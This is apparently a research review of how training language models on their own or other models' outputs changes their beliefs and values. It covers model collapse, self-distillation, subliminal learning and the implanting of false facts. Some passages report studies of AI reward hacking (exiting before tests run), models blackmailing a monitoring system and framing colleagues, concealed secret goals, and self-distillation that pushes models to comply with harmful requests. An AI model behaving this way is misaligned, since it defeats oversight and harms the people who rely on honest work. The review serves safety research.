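In the first round, Llama gained three times as much from its own pairs as from the fixed ones, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own. Zephyr did best when it trained on the fixed pairs first and then on its own pairs.

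The researchers think this happens because preference training has two stages. A weak model rarely writes the kind of answer that people prefer, so it first needs varied examples from outside. Once it can write such answers, it benefits more from high-quality examples, which it can now produce itself. To separate the effects of quality and variety from the effect of authorship, they also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama, which were better than the fixed pairs but less varied. In the first round, these pairs raised Zephyr's score to 13.5, almost the same as its own pairs did. When Zephyr had already trained on fixed pairs, Llama's pairs raised its score to 29.3, compared with 23.8 for more fixed pairs. Text from another model could therefore work much like Zephyr's own. However, the researchers measured variety by how much the difference in log-probability between the two responses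 in a pair fluctuated during training, which is only loosely related to variety in content.

They also propose a test for which stage a model has reached. The preference model compares the model's own answers with the fixed ones. If the model's answers win more than half the time, it should train on its own pairs. Before training, Llama's answers won 62% of comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%, which fits the results. But after Zephyr trained for a round on its own pairs, its answers won 58%, and it still gained more from the fixed pairs. The researchers attribute this to the lower quality of Zephyr's own pairs, which the test was supposed to detect.

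The results are weak evidence about values. The fixed pairs came from UltraFeedback, a standard collection. According to Bhatia and colleagues, the two responses in each pair differ mostly in things like length and tone, so a higher score could mean only that the model writes in a style the judge likes.

### Which differences a pair teaches

Other studies of preference training find both sources useful. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on its own pairs and on pairs from UltraFeedback. The model's own pairs worked better for mathematics and programming, by 5.7 and 7.0 percentage points, while the UltraFeedback pairs worked better for creative writing and personal recommendations, by about 3 points each. An equal mixture had the best overall score. Ethical advice may be closer to creative writing and recommendations, since it seldom has a single right answer.

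Li and Khashabi also tried to get more varied answers from the model itself, by asking it for different answers or sampling at a higher temperature, but this produced worse answers and worse results. When they selected training pairs from outside the model, choosing those of the highest quality usually worked better than choosing those to which the model assigned the highest probability.

The examples don't always need to be good, though. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, on pairs of answers from weak models. The preferred answers came from a 3-billion-parameter model, yet Tülu 3 performed as well as when it was trained on pairs with much better preferred answers. A stronger model may learn nothing from imitating a weak answer, but it can still learn which direction to change in from the contrast between that answer and an even weaker one.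 *Olmo 3* (2025) describes using this principle when fine-tuning on the better responses had stopped helping.

A contrast can also teach the wrong thing. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models on pairs of responses to 10,000 safety-related prompts. They then tried to jailbreak the models with 100 harmful requests. The table shows how often the jailbreaks succeeded on three of the six models.

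| Source of the pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer preferred to the model's own | 56% | 52% | 66% |
| Original dataset, labelled by people | 27% | 25% | 41% |
| Best and worst answers from 11 models | 30% | 5% | 39% |
| Best and worst of the model's own answers | 16% | 3% | 29% |

With GPT-4o's answers, the loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, but the models were the least safe in the table. Because GPT-4o had written every preferred answer, a model could reduce the loss by learning to recognise GPT-4o's writing. A simple classifier could tell the preferred and rejected answers apart almost perfectly. When both answers came from the same model, style was a weaker clue and the loss fell slowly. The rapid fall in loss was a warning sign here, but it came from using another model's text.

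The researchers couldn't identify the clue. They tested related pairs that set human-chosen answers against a model's own, but matching the answers for length and relevance and removing odd formatting did not make the models much safer. The human-labelled pairs did much better than the GPT-4o pairs even though neither answer came from the model being trained, so text from outside the model can't be the problem by itself.

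*AIR* (2025) got its best results by pairing one of the model's own answers with answers from outside the model. These mixed pairs scored 1.38 points higher than pairs taken entirely from outside and 2.56 points higher than pairs taken entirely from the model. That study measured general performance, and Wang and colleagues also found little difference between sources on general tests. The danger may be specific to safety, where a model can easily learn to sound right without refusing the right requests.

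### Difficulty, variety or damage

If examples from outside the model teach more because they are harder to fit, making them easier to fit should make them teach less. Li and colleagues found some evidence of this when they repeated their training with a system prompt that told the model to admit factual mistakes, which presumably made the admissions easier to predict. On two of the four tasks, the trained model then revealed nothing about its secret goals. However, a prompt that told the model to insist it was right increased what the model revealed on only one task, even though it should have made the admissions hardest to predict. A prompt describing a deeply honest character increased it on two. How the model interprets an example may therefore matter as much as how surprising the example is.

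Variety may explain the early advantage of fixed pairs in preference training, but it probably doesn't explain the results on admitting mistakes. The own-error and foreign-error versions used the same questions and number of examples. Chaurasia and colleagues also trained a model on all ten of GPT-4.1's answers to each question, right and wrong, which gave it about four or five times as many examples. That model still did much worse than the foreign-error model on the secret-goal tasks.

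Li and colleagues deliberately trained their model to give false answers, so the harm from training is harder to separate from the benefit. The model's 48% error rate is close to the share of false answers in the training data. Its inaccuracy carried over less widely than its honesty. The model did about as well as the original on three difficult tests of science, mathematics and expert knowledge, provided it reasoned step by step.

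De la Fuente and Conmy found a similar trade-off without deliberate falsehoods. Training a model on another model's answers changed its behavior more than training it on its own, but also lowered its science scores more. The trade-off may be avoidable, however, because Anthropic's difficult advice examples also had broad effects, and Claude had written and revised them itself.

To keep the damage from self-report training away from users, Li and colleagues suggest having an unmodified GPT-4.1 do the work. A trained copy then answers questions about the transcript as if it had done the work itself. The copy was nearly as good at detecting secret goals, with an F1 score of 0.90 instead of 0.98, but it revealed fewer details and was easier to mislead with an innocent cover story. This method could help a developer catch a dishonest model, but it wouldn't make the model that does the work more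 honest.

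## Training on own outputs over many rounds

Most of the experiments so far trained a model on its own text once or twice. Developers may repeat the process, with each trained model writing the text for the next. A change too small to notice in one round can become large if every round shifts the model in the same direction. Errors in random directions can also add up.

### Refitting a bell curve to its own samples

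The simplest case involves no language at all. Someone draws n numbers from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with variance σ². They fit a new Gaussian to those numbers, draw n numbers from the new one, fit again, and so on. The fit with the lowest loss uses the sample's mean and the average squared distance from that mean, s². The sample mean itself varies around the true mean with variance σ²/n, and the fit misses this part of the spread:

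E[s²] = σ² − σ²/n = σ² (n − 1)/n

After t rounds, the expected variance is σ² multiplied by ((n − 1)/n)^t. With 100 numbers per round, it halves in about 69 rounds.

Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant, but the curve still collapses. Suppose chance multiplies the variance by 1.2 or 0.8 in each round, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but a rise and a fall together multiply the variance by 0.96, so it shrinks in a typical run, while a few runs with enormous growth keep the average from falling. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance goes to zero with probability one. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), only a sample that grows faster than linearly from round to round prevents collapse in this set-up.

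Opinions are more like categories than numbers. Suppose a model expresses a minority view in 2% of its answers and writes 50 answers for the next round of training. There is a 36% chance that none of them contains the view, and a model that fitted those answers exactly would never express it again. With 3,000 answers, the view is almost certain to appear in the first round, but its share still changes randomly from round to round. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) shows that these changes stop only when all the answers fall into one category. The chance that a given category is the one left equals its original share, so the minority view eventually disappears 98% of the time.

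### Model collapse and the original data

Shumailov and colleagues tested for this process, which they called model collapse, by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation of every passage, and these continuations became the next model's training set. Over nine generations, perplexity on real articles rose by 20 to 28 points from a starting value of 34. The researchers had reason to expect little change, because a model's own outputs produce very small gradients. When they kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, performance fell only slightly.

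There were causes besides chance. The models generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so the text was less varied than a faithful sample. In the runs without original data, each model also trained on its dataset five times. In the self-training runs of *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, where entropy fell by 60%, training on each answer twice caused most of the drop and truncated sampling caused the rest. The truncation also reinforced itself, forcing the most likely token at 73% of positions at first and 90% by the end. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely changed overall, but it fell from 87% to 80% among the fifth of answers the model was most confident about.

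Some fast collapses may be caused by a software fault that reuses the same random draws when generating text. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) trained StableLM-2-1.6B on its own continuations for three generations. In a run that used the same sequence of draws for every prompt in every generation, the share of distinct four-word phrases fell from 98% to 15%. When the draws changed between generations, the share ended at 95%. Identical draws favour the same words at the same positions, training makes those words more probable, and the next round favours them again. Without this fault, five of eight models drifted slowly. The other three became incoherent although their phrases remained varied, so a diversity score alone would not have revealed the damage.

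The main reply to the prediction of collapse is that developers can keep their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models on children's stories. The loss on held-out stories rose when each model's stories replaced the previous training set, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added them to the original set and all the stories generated since.

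They explain the difference with a linear model whose data contain random noise. If new data replace old, every round adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, the data from round i are only 1/i of the total, which reduces that round's contribution to the squared error by a factor of i². Since

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

the total error stays bounded. The size of the training set can't explain this result by itself. When the training set grew at the same rate but contained only the latest model's text, the language models still got worse, though more slowly.

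*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) goes further and argues that repeated Gaussian fitting can avoid collapse even if real data dwindle. These guarantees concern overall error, so a model can still lose rare features. In a test on face images, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulating data preserved broad variation such as gender, but the generated faces no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories. A language model could likewise stay polite but lose a value that comes up in only one conversation in a thousand.

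### What happens to opinions and traits

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) interprets the loss of rare outputs as the erasure of cultural, linguistic and demographic minorities. This interpretation follows from the theory if minority content is rare in the training text, but it is not a measurement of anyone's opinions.

Measurements of bias bear more directly on the question. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tracked how strongly models associated professions with demographic groups over repeated training on synthetic text. The disparities grew before ordinary measures of language modelling showed much damage, and while the models were still getting better at predicting their training text. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), political bias also changed over the generations, but whether it grew, shrank or reversed depended on the lean of the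 human text at the start.

Changes in style can hide such losses. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, followed five models through eleven generations. Hedges, connectives and dashes became more common, while questions, parentheses and subjunctives nearly disappeared. Such text could seem more careful to a reader even though the model asked fewer questions.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait survives repeated training on a model's own outputs. They gave each model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, cynicism about people and a superstitious faith in luck. In each round, the latest model answered questions about personal dilemmas, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on its answers. The trait usually persisted or faded. With enough examples per round, one trait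 lasted for 20 rounds without growing stronger.

Results were erratic with small datasets. When the researchers used 24 examples to teach the faith in luck, the trait grew over the rounds in some runs until the answers were mostly lucky emojis. With 26 examples, it almost vanished by the sixth round. In similar tests that used documents instead of chat answers, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials.

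Preference training gave a different result. Roe and colleagues repeatedly trained a model to prefer its latest answers to those of the original model. Traits reliably grew, sometimes to an extreme, when each round continued from the latest weights, but this growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original weights. Restarting limits what each round can pass on, because only the text carries over, while continued training also keeps every earlier change to the weights.

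None of these studies followed a rare moral conviction through successive rounds, so the loss of rare values is a reasonable prediction from the theory, supported indirectly by work on bias and language. It has been easier to show that common traits persist.

### Repeated self-distillation as a growing constraint

A model can also lose rare patterns without random sampling. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, analysed a model trained on its predecessor's predictions. They call this self-distillation, although the teacher sees no extra context. Each round includes regularisation, a penalty that favours simpler solutions.

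A simplified version with a fixed penalty c shows how this works. The model represents its predictions as a sum of patterns, and each round multiplies a pattern of strength d by

d / (d + c)

If c is 1, a pattern of strength 99 keeps 99% of its size each round, and a pattern of strength 1 keeps half. After five rounds, the strong pattern has 95% of its original size and the weak one has 3%. Mobahi and colleagues prove that repeated rounds progressively limit the patterns a model can use. A few rounds may help because weak patterns are often noise, but further rounds remove real detail and worsen performance.

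Unlike the shrinking of the bell curve, this loss would occur even with unlimited samples. The proof covers models that fit a curve to data, so applying it to values is only an analogy. But if the analogy holds, a general habit of honesty would survive many rounds more easily than a subtle exception, such as one for a friend's surprise party.

### Safe answers that lead to unsafe behaviour

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (October 2026) reported a much more serious kind of drift in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. They started with Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B, which both gave safe answers or refusals to all 20 harmful requests in the training set. They used self-distillation, giving the teacher a short cue as extra context, either the approving word "Excellent" or the irrelevant remark "I like Owls". After every update, the student became the new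 teacher.

The researchers then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, 440 unsafe requests not in the training set. In the off-policy version, where the teacher wrote the answers, training with the approving cue raised compliance from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4. In the on-policy version, where the student wrote the answers without the cue, compliance reached 47% to 57% with the same cue. The remark about owls raised it to 73% for Qwen3. A second safety test showed the same pattern.

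These figures show the drift at its worst. The researchers used other questions from the two tests to pick the stage of training at which each model was most harmful while still coherent. With longer training, the models eventually produced nonsense.

The control experiments point to the repeated updating of the teacher as the cause:

- When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the original teacher's 20 safe answers, compliance fell slightly.
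- When they kept the teacher frozen during off-policy self-distillation, compliance did not rise.
- A cue telling the model not to help did not make it less safe.
- With either of the two harmless cues in its prompt, the starting model was no more compliant than without it.

Mixing harmless requests into the training set usually reduced the effect but rarely prevented it. The table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench after training with the approving cue. Each result comes from one trained model.

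| Harmful share of training requests | Qwen3, off-policy | Qwen3, on-policy | Phi-4, off-policy | Phi-4, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31% | 31% | 26% | 26% |
| 25% | 72% | 14% | 90% | 75% |
| 50% | 84% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| 75% | 88% | 49% | 99% | 79% |

On-policy training usually caused less drift, but Phi-4 with an even mixture was an exception. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not cause the effect by themselves, although the researchers found some harmless requests that did.

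In another experiment, feedback from a simulated user who was friendly and accepted refusals replaced the fixed cue. Qwen3's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64% off-policy and 55% on-policy. In the on-policy version, the simulated user was instructed to be positive about every answer. It praised refusals at first but would also have praised unsafe answers once they appeared, so its feedback was less harmless in later rounds.

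Larger models drifted further in tests of Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The smallest became slightly safer, while the largest became much less safe, with its SORRY-Bench score rising by 64 percentage points. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly to anything in their context, so a cue shifts their predictions more. The trained 14B models did as well as before on school arithmetic and instruction following, so ordinary tests of ability would not have revealed the problem.

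The researchers tentatively suggest that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, and repetition amplifies the change. The difference between a frozen and a moving teacher can be large, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model starts to comply with a request 0.1% of the time, and the cue multiplies the odds of compliance by 1.65. A student that matches a frozen teacher perfectly ends at 0.17%. If the student instead becomes the teacher after each round, the odds grow by the same factor every time, and compliance passes 50% after 14 rounds. The gap between teacher and student on this choice never exceeds about 0.03 nats, so the loss would look small throughout.

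This example assumes that the cue favours compliance from the start. Judging by the starting model's answers, it didn't in the experiment, so something must change the cue's effect during training. The researchers can't yet predict which cues are dangerous. Their set-up was also unusual, with only 20 requests repeated many times and no reward for safe behaviour.

The result is consistent with the safety training by Fu and colleagues, which also used self-distillation but kept the teacher frozen and gave it a safety prompt. But it means that checking the first round's text is not enough, because a developer who read all 20 original answers would have found nothing wrong with them.

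### Losing the habit of reconsidering

Self-distillation can also damage a model when the teacher's context is correct and useful. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (July 2026), Kaur, Ri and colleagues studied models that reason at length before answering. The student wrote its own reasoning about a mathematics problem, and the teacher, a frozen copy that had seen the full solution, scored every token. All five models did worse on competition problems afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B lost the most, with accuracy falling from 37.2% to 30.8% (a 17% relative drop), while OLMo-7B-Think lost less than one percentage point.

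To separate the effect of the solution from the effect of the training method, the researchers also used the larger Qwen3-8B as a teacher.

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Larger teacher without the solution | 39.2% |
| Larger teacher with the solution | 35.0% |
| Copy of itself with the solution | 30.8% |

The damage appeared mainly when the models could think at length. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did about as well as the originals or better. At 32,000 tokens or more, they generally matched the originals or did worse, and their answers were much shorter. The training text was limited to about 4,000 tokens, but the text in the run that helped was also short. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm than showing it the whole solution.

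A teacher model that is given the solution has little need for words like "wait" or "maybe". Kaur and colleagues found that it penalized these words in the student's reasoning, whereas a teacher without the solution favored them. The share of positions where the teacher rated several continuations as plausible fell from about 8% to 3.5%. The student learned to write as directly as the teacher, but it had no solution at test time and still needed to check its work.

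The loss appeared in a single training run with a fixed teacher, so it doesn't require many rounds. Nobody has tested whether ethical reasoning suffers in the same way. It plausibly could if the teacher has the approved verdict in its prompt and the student learns to reach verdicts without considering what might be wrong with them.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In all these cases, a reader could look for the change in the text. But Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from text with no visible connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. For example, they told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of random numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. They then trained a student, a copy of the same original model, on the numbers without the owl instruction, and it began to name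 owls as its favourite animal.

The effect can be very strong. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a teacher biased toward cats. The trained student named cats in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 2.9% for a control student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the two models' shared starting point. In a simplified version, the student has weights θ and the teacher has θ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that includes the trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J describes how the outputs respond to the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ, and

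Δᵀ (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's weights, whatever the inputs are about. This is not guaranteed if the student starts from different weights. The argument applies most directly to a teacher that acquired its trait by fine-tuning. A teacher with an instruction in its prompt has the same weights as the student, but the instruction may act much like a small change to those weights.

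Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much of a shared origin a teacher and student need for a preference to transfer. When a small teacher and student were the same model, 97% of trained students favoured the teacher's preferred animal more than any control student did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points among those students. When the two had different starting weights and had read their pretraining data in a different order, 19% did, and the median increase was under one point. A shared origin is therefore not required, but it makes a large difference. A model trained on text it wrote itself has this shared origin by definition.

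Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt, close to its rate of 8.9% before training.

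In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute the first of these claims. They tuned the learning rate separately for each LoRA size and found that the smallest adapters transferred the trait best. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that loved cats, a student with the smallest adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. Penalizing large weight changes also strengthened the transfer, as did adding examples. With far more data, training all the weights transferred the trait too. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) got the same result by biasing the teacher through its internal activations.

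Developers often use such constraints to keep fine-tuning from changing a model too much. Feng and colleagues suggest that the constraints favour simple solutions, and that learning to "love cats" may be a simpler way to reproduce the teacher's numbers than making thousands of separate adjustments. If so, a method meant to limit change could cause training on a narrow task to affect the model's behaviour more broadly.

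Subliminal learning is strong evidence that harmless-looking text can change a model a lot even when it is easy to fit. The loss on the numbers is high, since a random choice among 1,000 has an entropy of 6.9 nats, but training can only reduce the part that comes from the difference between a model and the same model with one extra sentence in its prompt. That difference may be small, but training on the numbers still transfers the trait. The effect of training depends on the direction in which the difference moves the weights as well as on its size.

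Filtering the text doesn't reliably help. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) started with teacher models that had become misaligned through narrow fine-tuning, and used another AI model to remove their visibly misaligned outputs. Students trained on the remaining outputs still became misaligned, though less than their teachers. In on-policy distillation, filtering out 15% to 20% of the student's samples made no difference to the final rate of misalignment.

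The same mechanism could pass on good traits. A teacher given a prompt about honesty might make its student more honest even if its answers never mention honesty. If so, a model's own outputs could teach it more than their wording suggests. But the best-studied traits are simple preferences for animals, and even these are easy to miss. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when asked for something unrelated, such as a short story.

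## Tests that separate new wording from new values

Asking for a favourite animal in one word missed preferences that the student models had. The opposite error is more worrying when testing values, because a model may pass only because it has learned to sound right. A useful test is one that a model would fail if only its wording had changed. The test also has to match the kind of shallowness in question, since a behaviour may fail to carry over to new situations, give way under pressure, or disappear after further training.

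The most developed tests of this kind are for factual beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in language models and measured "belief depth", meaning how closely an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining. They tested generality (whether the model uses the fact in indirectly related tasks), robustness (whether it keeps to the fact when challenged) and internal representation (whether the network represents the fact similarly to genuine knowledge).

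Their 24 false facts ranged from the plausible, such as a golfer's refusal to join a rival tour, to the absurd, such as an inverse cube law of gravity. They compared three ways of implanting each fact in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct:

- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- **Direct editing.** A method called AlphaEdit altered selected weights so that the model linked a subject to a new object.
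- **Synthetic documents.** The researchers fine-tuned the model on 40,000 machine-written articles, textbook pages and similar texts that assumed the fact was true. These came to about 20 million tokens, and the researchers mixed in as many ordinary web pages.

### New situations

One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test how far the model generalized this, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long the ovens last. A model that had only learned to recite the temperature would give the false figure when asked directly but estimate the budget as the original model did. Models given the false facts through prompts or synthetic documents passed these tests for most facts, while directly edited models mostly failed.

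The researchers also produced something close to a restyled model by training on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description of the fact. It did about as well on direct questions as the model trained on varied documents, but much worse on the indirect ones. Similarly, thousands of rewordings of "Ask her first" might teach a model only about diaries. A developer who samples many answers from one model would have to watch for this kind of repetition.

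A model that brings up its lesson everywhere can score too high on a generality test. Models trained only on synthetic documents mentioned the implanted subject in conversations where it was barely relevant. One that had learned a false story about a drug's approval mentioned the drug when giving advice on writing a novel. Adding web pages to the training data reduced the problem, as did starting each document with a marker excluded from the loss. A model that mentions privacy in every reply could also score too high, so the test should include situations where privacy is irrelevant or where disclosure is right.

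Tests can also be too close to the training text. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents in which AI systems behave well, another on 230,000 in which they behave badly, and a third on neither set. Both sets came from *Alignment Pretraining*. All three copies were then trained to reason about mathematics and programming, with no safety training.

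On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the three copies ranked as expected. On most of the seven chat tests, the copy that had read about good behaviour scored about the same as the copy that had read about bad behaviour. On one, which measured sustained concern for people's wellbeing, the copy that had read about bad behaviour did better. When the copies acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. A developer who used only the multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the training worked. Anthropic's staged dilemmas were a harder test of its advice data, because the model had to act instead of giving advice.

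Tests are more informative when they differ from the training text, because the same answers can be consistent with several values. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended values they had been trained on beforehand. A test that resembled the fine-tuning examples could easily have missed the difference.

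### Pressure and role-play

To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the false claim, and had Claude argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim. Models trained on synthetic documents usually kept it unless it was absurd, and some tried to persuade Claude that it was true. Letting a Qwen3-32B model trained on such documents reason for up to about 1,200 tokens made little difference.

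As a control, the researchers also told a model to pretend that the false fact was true. It did well on ordinary questions, but its score dropped when they told it to scrutinise its beliefs. A restyled model might likewise keep its considerate tone under pressure but change its decision, so a test of values should score the decision. Chaurasia and colleagues' concealment test, for instance, scored whether the model disowned its error.

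A single robustness score can hide contradictions. For example, one model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Resistance to argument is a worse measure of values than of factual beliefs, because the right choice can depend on the circumstances. A model that respects privacy should still read a stranger's medical card if the stranger is unconscious. Tests should therefore apply pressure through insistence, flattery or disguise, without adding facts that would justify a different choice. A separate set of questions should add such facts and check that the model changes its answer.

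Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour beyond the training domains, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses, so this result counts against the idea that a model's own outputs can teach values only superficially. It doesn't show whether text from another source would have worked better.

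The LessWrong post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* raises a more basic objection, that current tests can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that is pretending to. It suggests implanting harmful beliefs as a partial remedy, because a model might refuse to pretend to hold those. Pretending to hold a value might be as good as holding it if the model did so in every situation. The danger is that it stops pretending in a situation that nobody tested.

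*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) shows how a test can reward wording. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B to believe whatever fact appeared between special tags in its prompt. Each training example paired a tagged fact with a document written as if the fact were true. A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without naming the tags or the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts, the model met this standard 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000.

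When the original model went along with a tagged fact, it nearly always mentioned where the fact came from. Some of the rise is therefore a change in what the model says about its sources, not in what it does. Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to discourage such mentions, which raised the scores further. In some tests, the scores reached about the level of models trained on documents about a single fact, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that they became harder to trust because the training targeted the measure itself. When a user questioned the answer and then cited authorities against it, the model still gave in more often than the document-trained models.

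### Looking inside the model

Because a model can learn to say the right thing, researchers also examine its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Slocum and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on activations from general-knowledge questions to tell true statements from false ones. They then applied the probes to the false facts they had implanted. The probes classified most of these facts as true, whether they were implanted by prompting or by training on synthetic documents. Prompted models often gave the facts up when challenged, so the probe result alone is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

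The researchers also ran a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, using 20 implanted false facts, 20 implanted true ones and 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. The probe recognised most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before. Recognising a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because the synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages and the probe may have detected that difference.

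Sutradhar and Roger instead used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into words, and counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words appeared often when the original model processed a false fact in the tags, but not when the trained model did, which suggests that more than its wording had changed.

Beliefs took hold more deeply when they were already plausible to the model. Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility as the probability that the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. On most tests, this probability explained about 60% of the variation in how well the fact took hold. A model can therefore learn content deeply even when it accepts that content easily. But the measure concerns only the plausibility of a claim, and the wording of a particular text may still be improbable to the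 model when the claim is plausible.

The framework covers isolated facts, and Slocum and colleagues say that safety work may need to implant normative beliefs as well. Even such a belief would not be enough to establish a value, because a model could represent "reading private letters is wrong" as true and still read them. Measuring how far the model diverges from the original at each token wouldn't be enough either, because it shows where responses have changed but not whether the choices carry over to other situations.

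### A belief that passed the tests but failed at its purpose

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a model that passed tests of generality and robustness but still learned the wrong lesson from later training. The study concerned reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by making its program exit before the tests can run. Models that learn to do this can also become deceptive or harmful in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A known remedy is to tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to hack, but the misconduct doesn't spread to other situations.

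Jose and Stastny asked whether a belief implanted beforehand could have the same effect. They used Claude to generate about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) in which reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix flaws. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these documents and an equal number of ordinary ones.

They then gave the model eleven tests, most of them adapted from Slocum and colleagues. They asked it direct questions, set it tasks where the belief mattered only indirectly, and challenged it with warnings, self-criticism and debate. They also had it judge examples of the cheating it would later learn. In all four groups of tests, the trained model expressed the belief significantly more often than the original model. They did not use probes.

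The models then went through reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, under a prompt that described two ways to cheat. By the end, the models that had learned to hack did so almost every time. The researchers scored misalignment from 0 to 1 by averaging ten measures, including how often the model used blackmail to stop a monitoring system and how often it framed a colleague.

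The document-trained models became more misaligned than models that had not read the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for the models that had not. Models told during training that hacking was acceptable scored about the same as models that never learned to hack.

Some of the difference existed before the reinforcement learning, because the documents alone raised the monitoring measure from about 0 to 0.9. The researchers can't fully explain this, and the table omits that measure.

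| Model | Before learning to hack | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override the model's existing association between reward hacking and bad conduct, which presumably came from pretraining. More text about hacking may even have strengthened that association. To test this, they taught another copy of the model a new association, using 19,000 documents in which AI systems that hack also judge actions by their consequences. After learning to hack, this copy gave reasons based on consequences much more often, while learning to hack had no such effect on the original model. The documents could therefore steer what the model learned later, at least when they didn't have to override an existing association.

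The content of the first set of documents may also have contributed to the failure. The magazine article praises systems that find loopholes and report them, but the reinforcement learning rewarded cheating without any report. A model that applied the article's standard might have classed its own cheating as bad conduct. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the document-trained model expressed more approval of such cheating than the original did. The researchers tested only one model in one training environment, and they used LoRA instead of training all the weights. They accept that a larger or more specific set of documents might have worked.

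Llama was trained on documents written by Claude, so training on another model's text can also produce a change that looks deep but isn't. The experiment suggests an additional test for values. A developer could train a model to respect privacy, then train it on office work that rewards speed, and see whether it starts reading letters it doesn't need to open.

### Further training as a test

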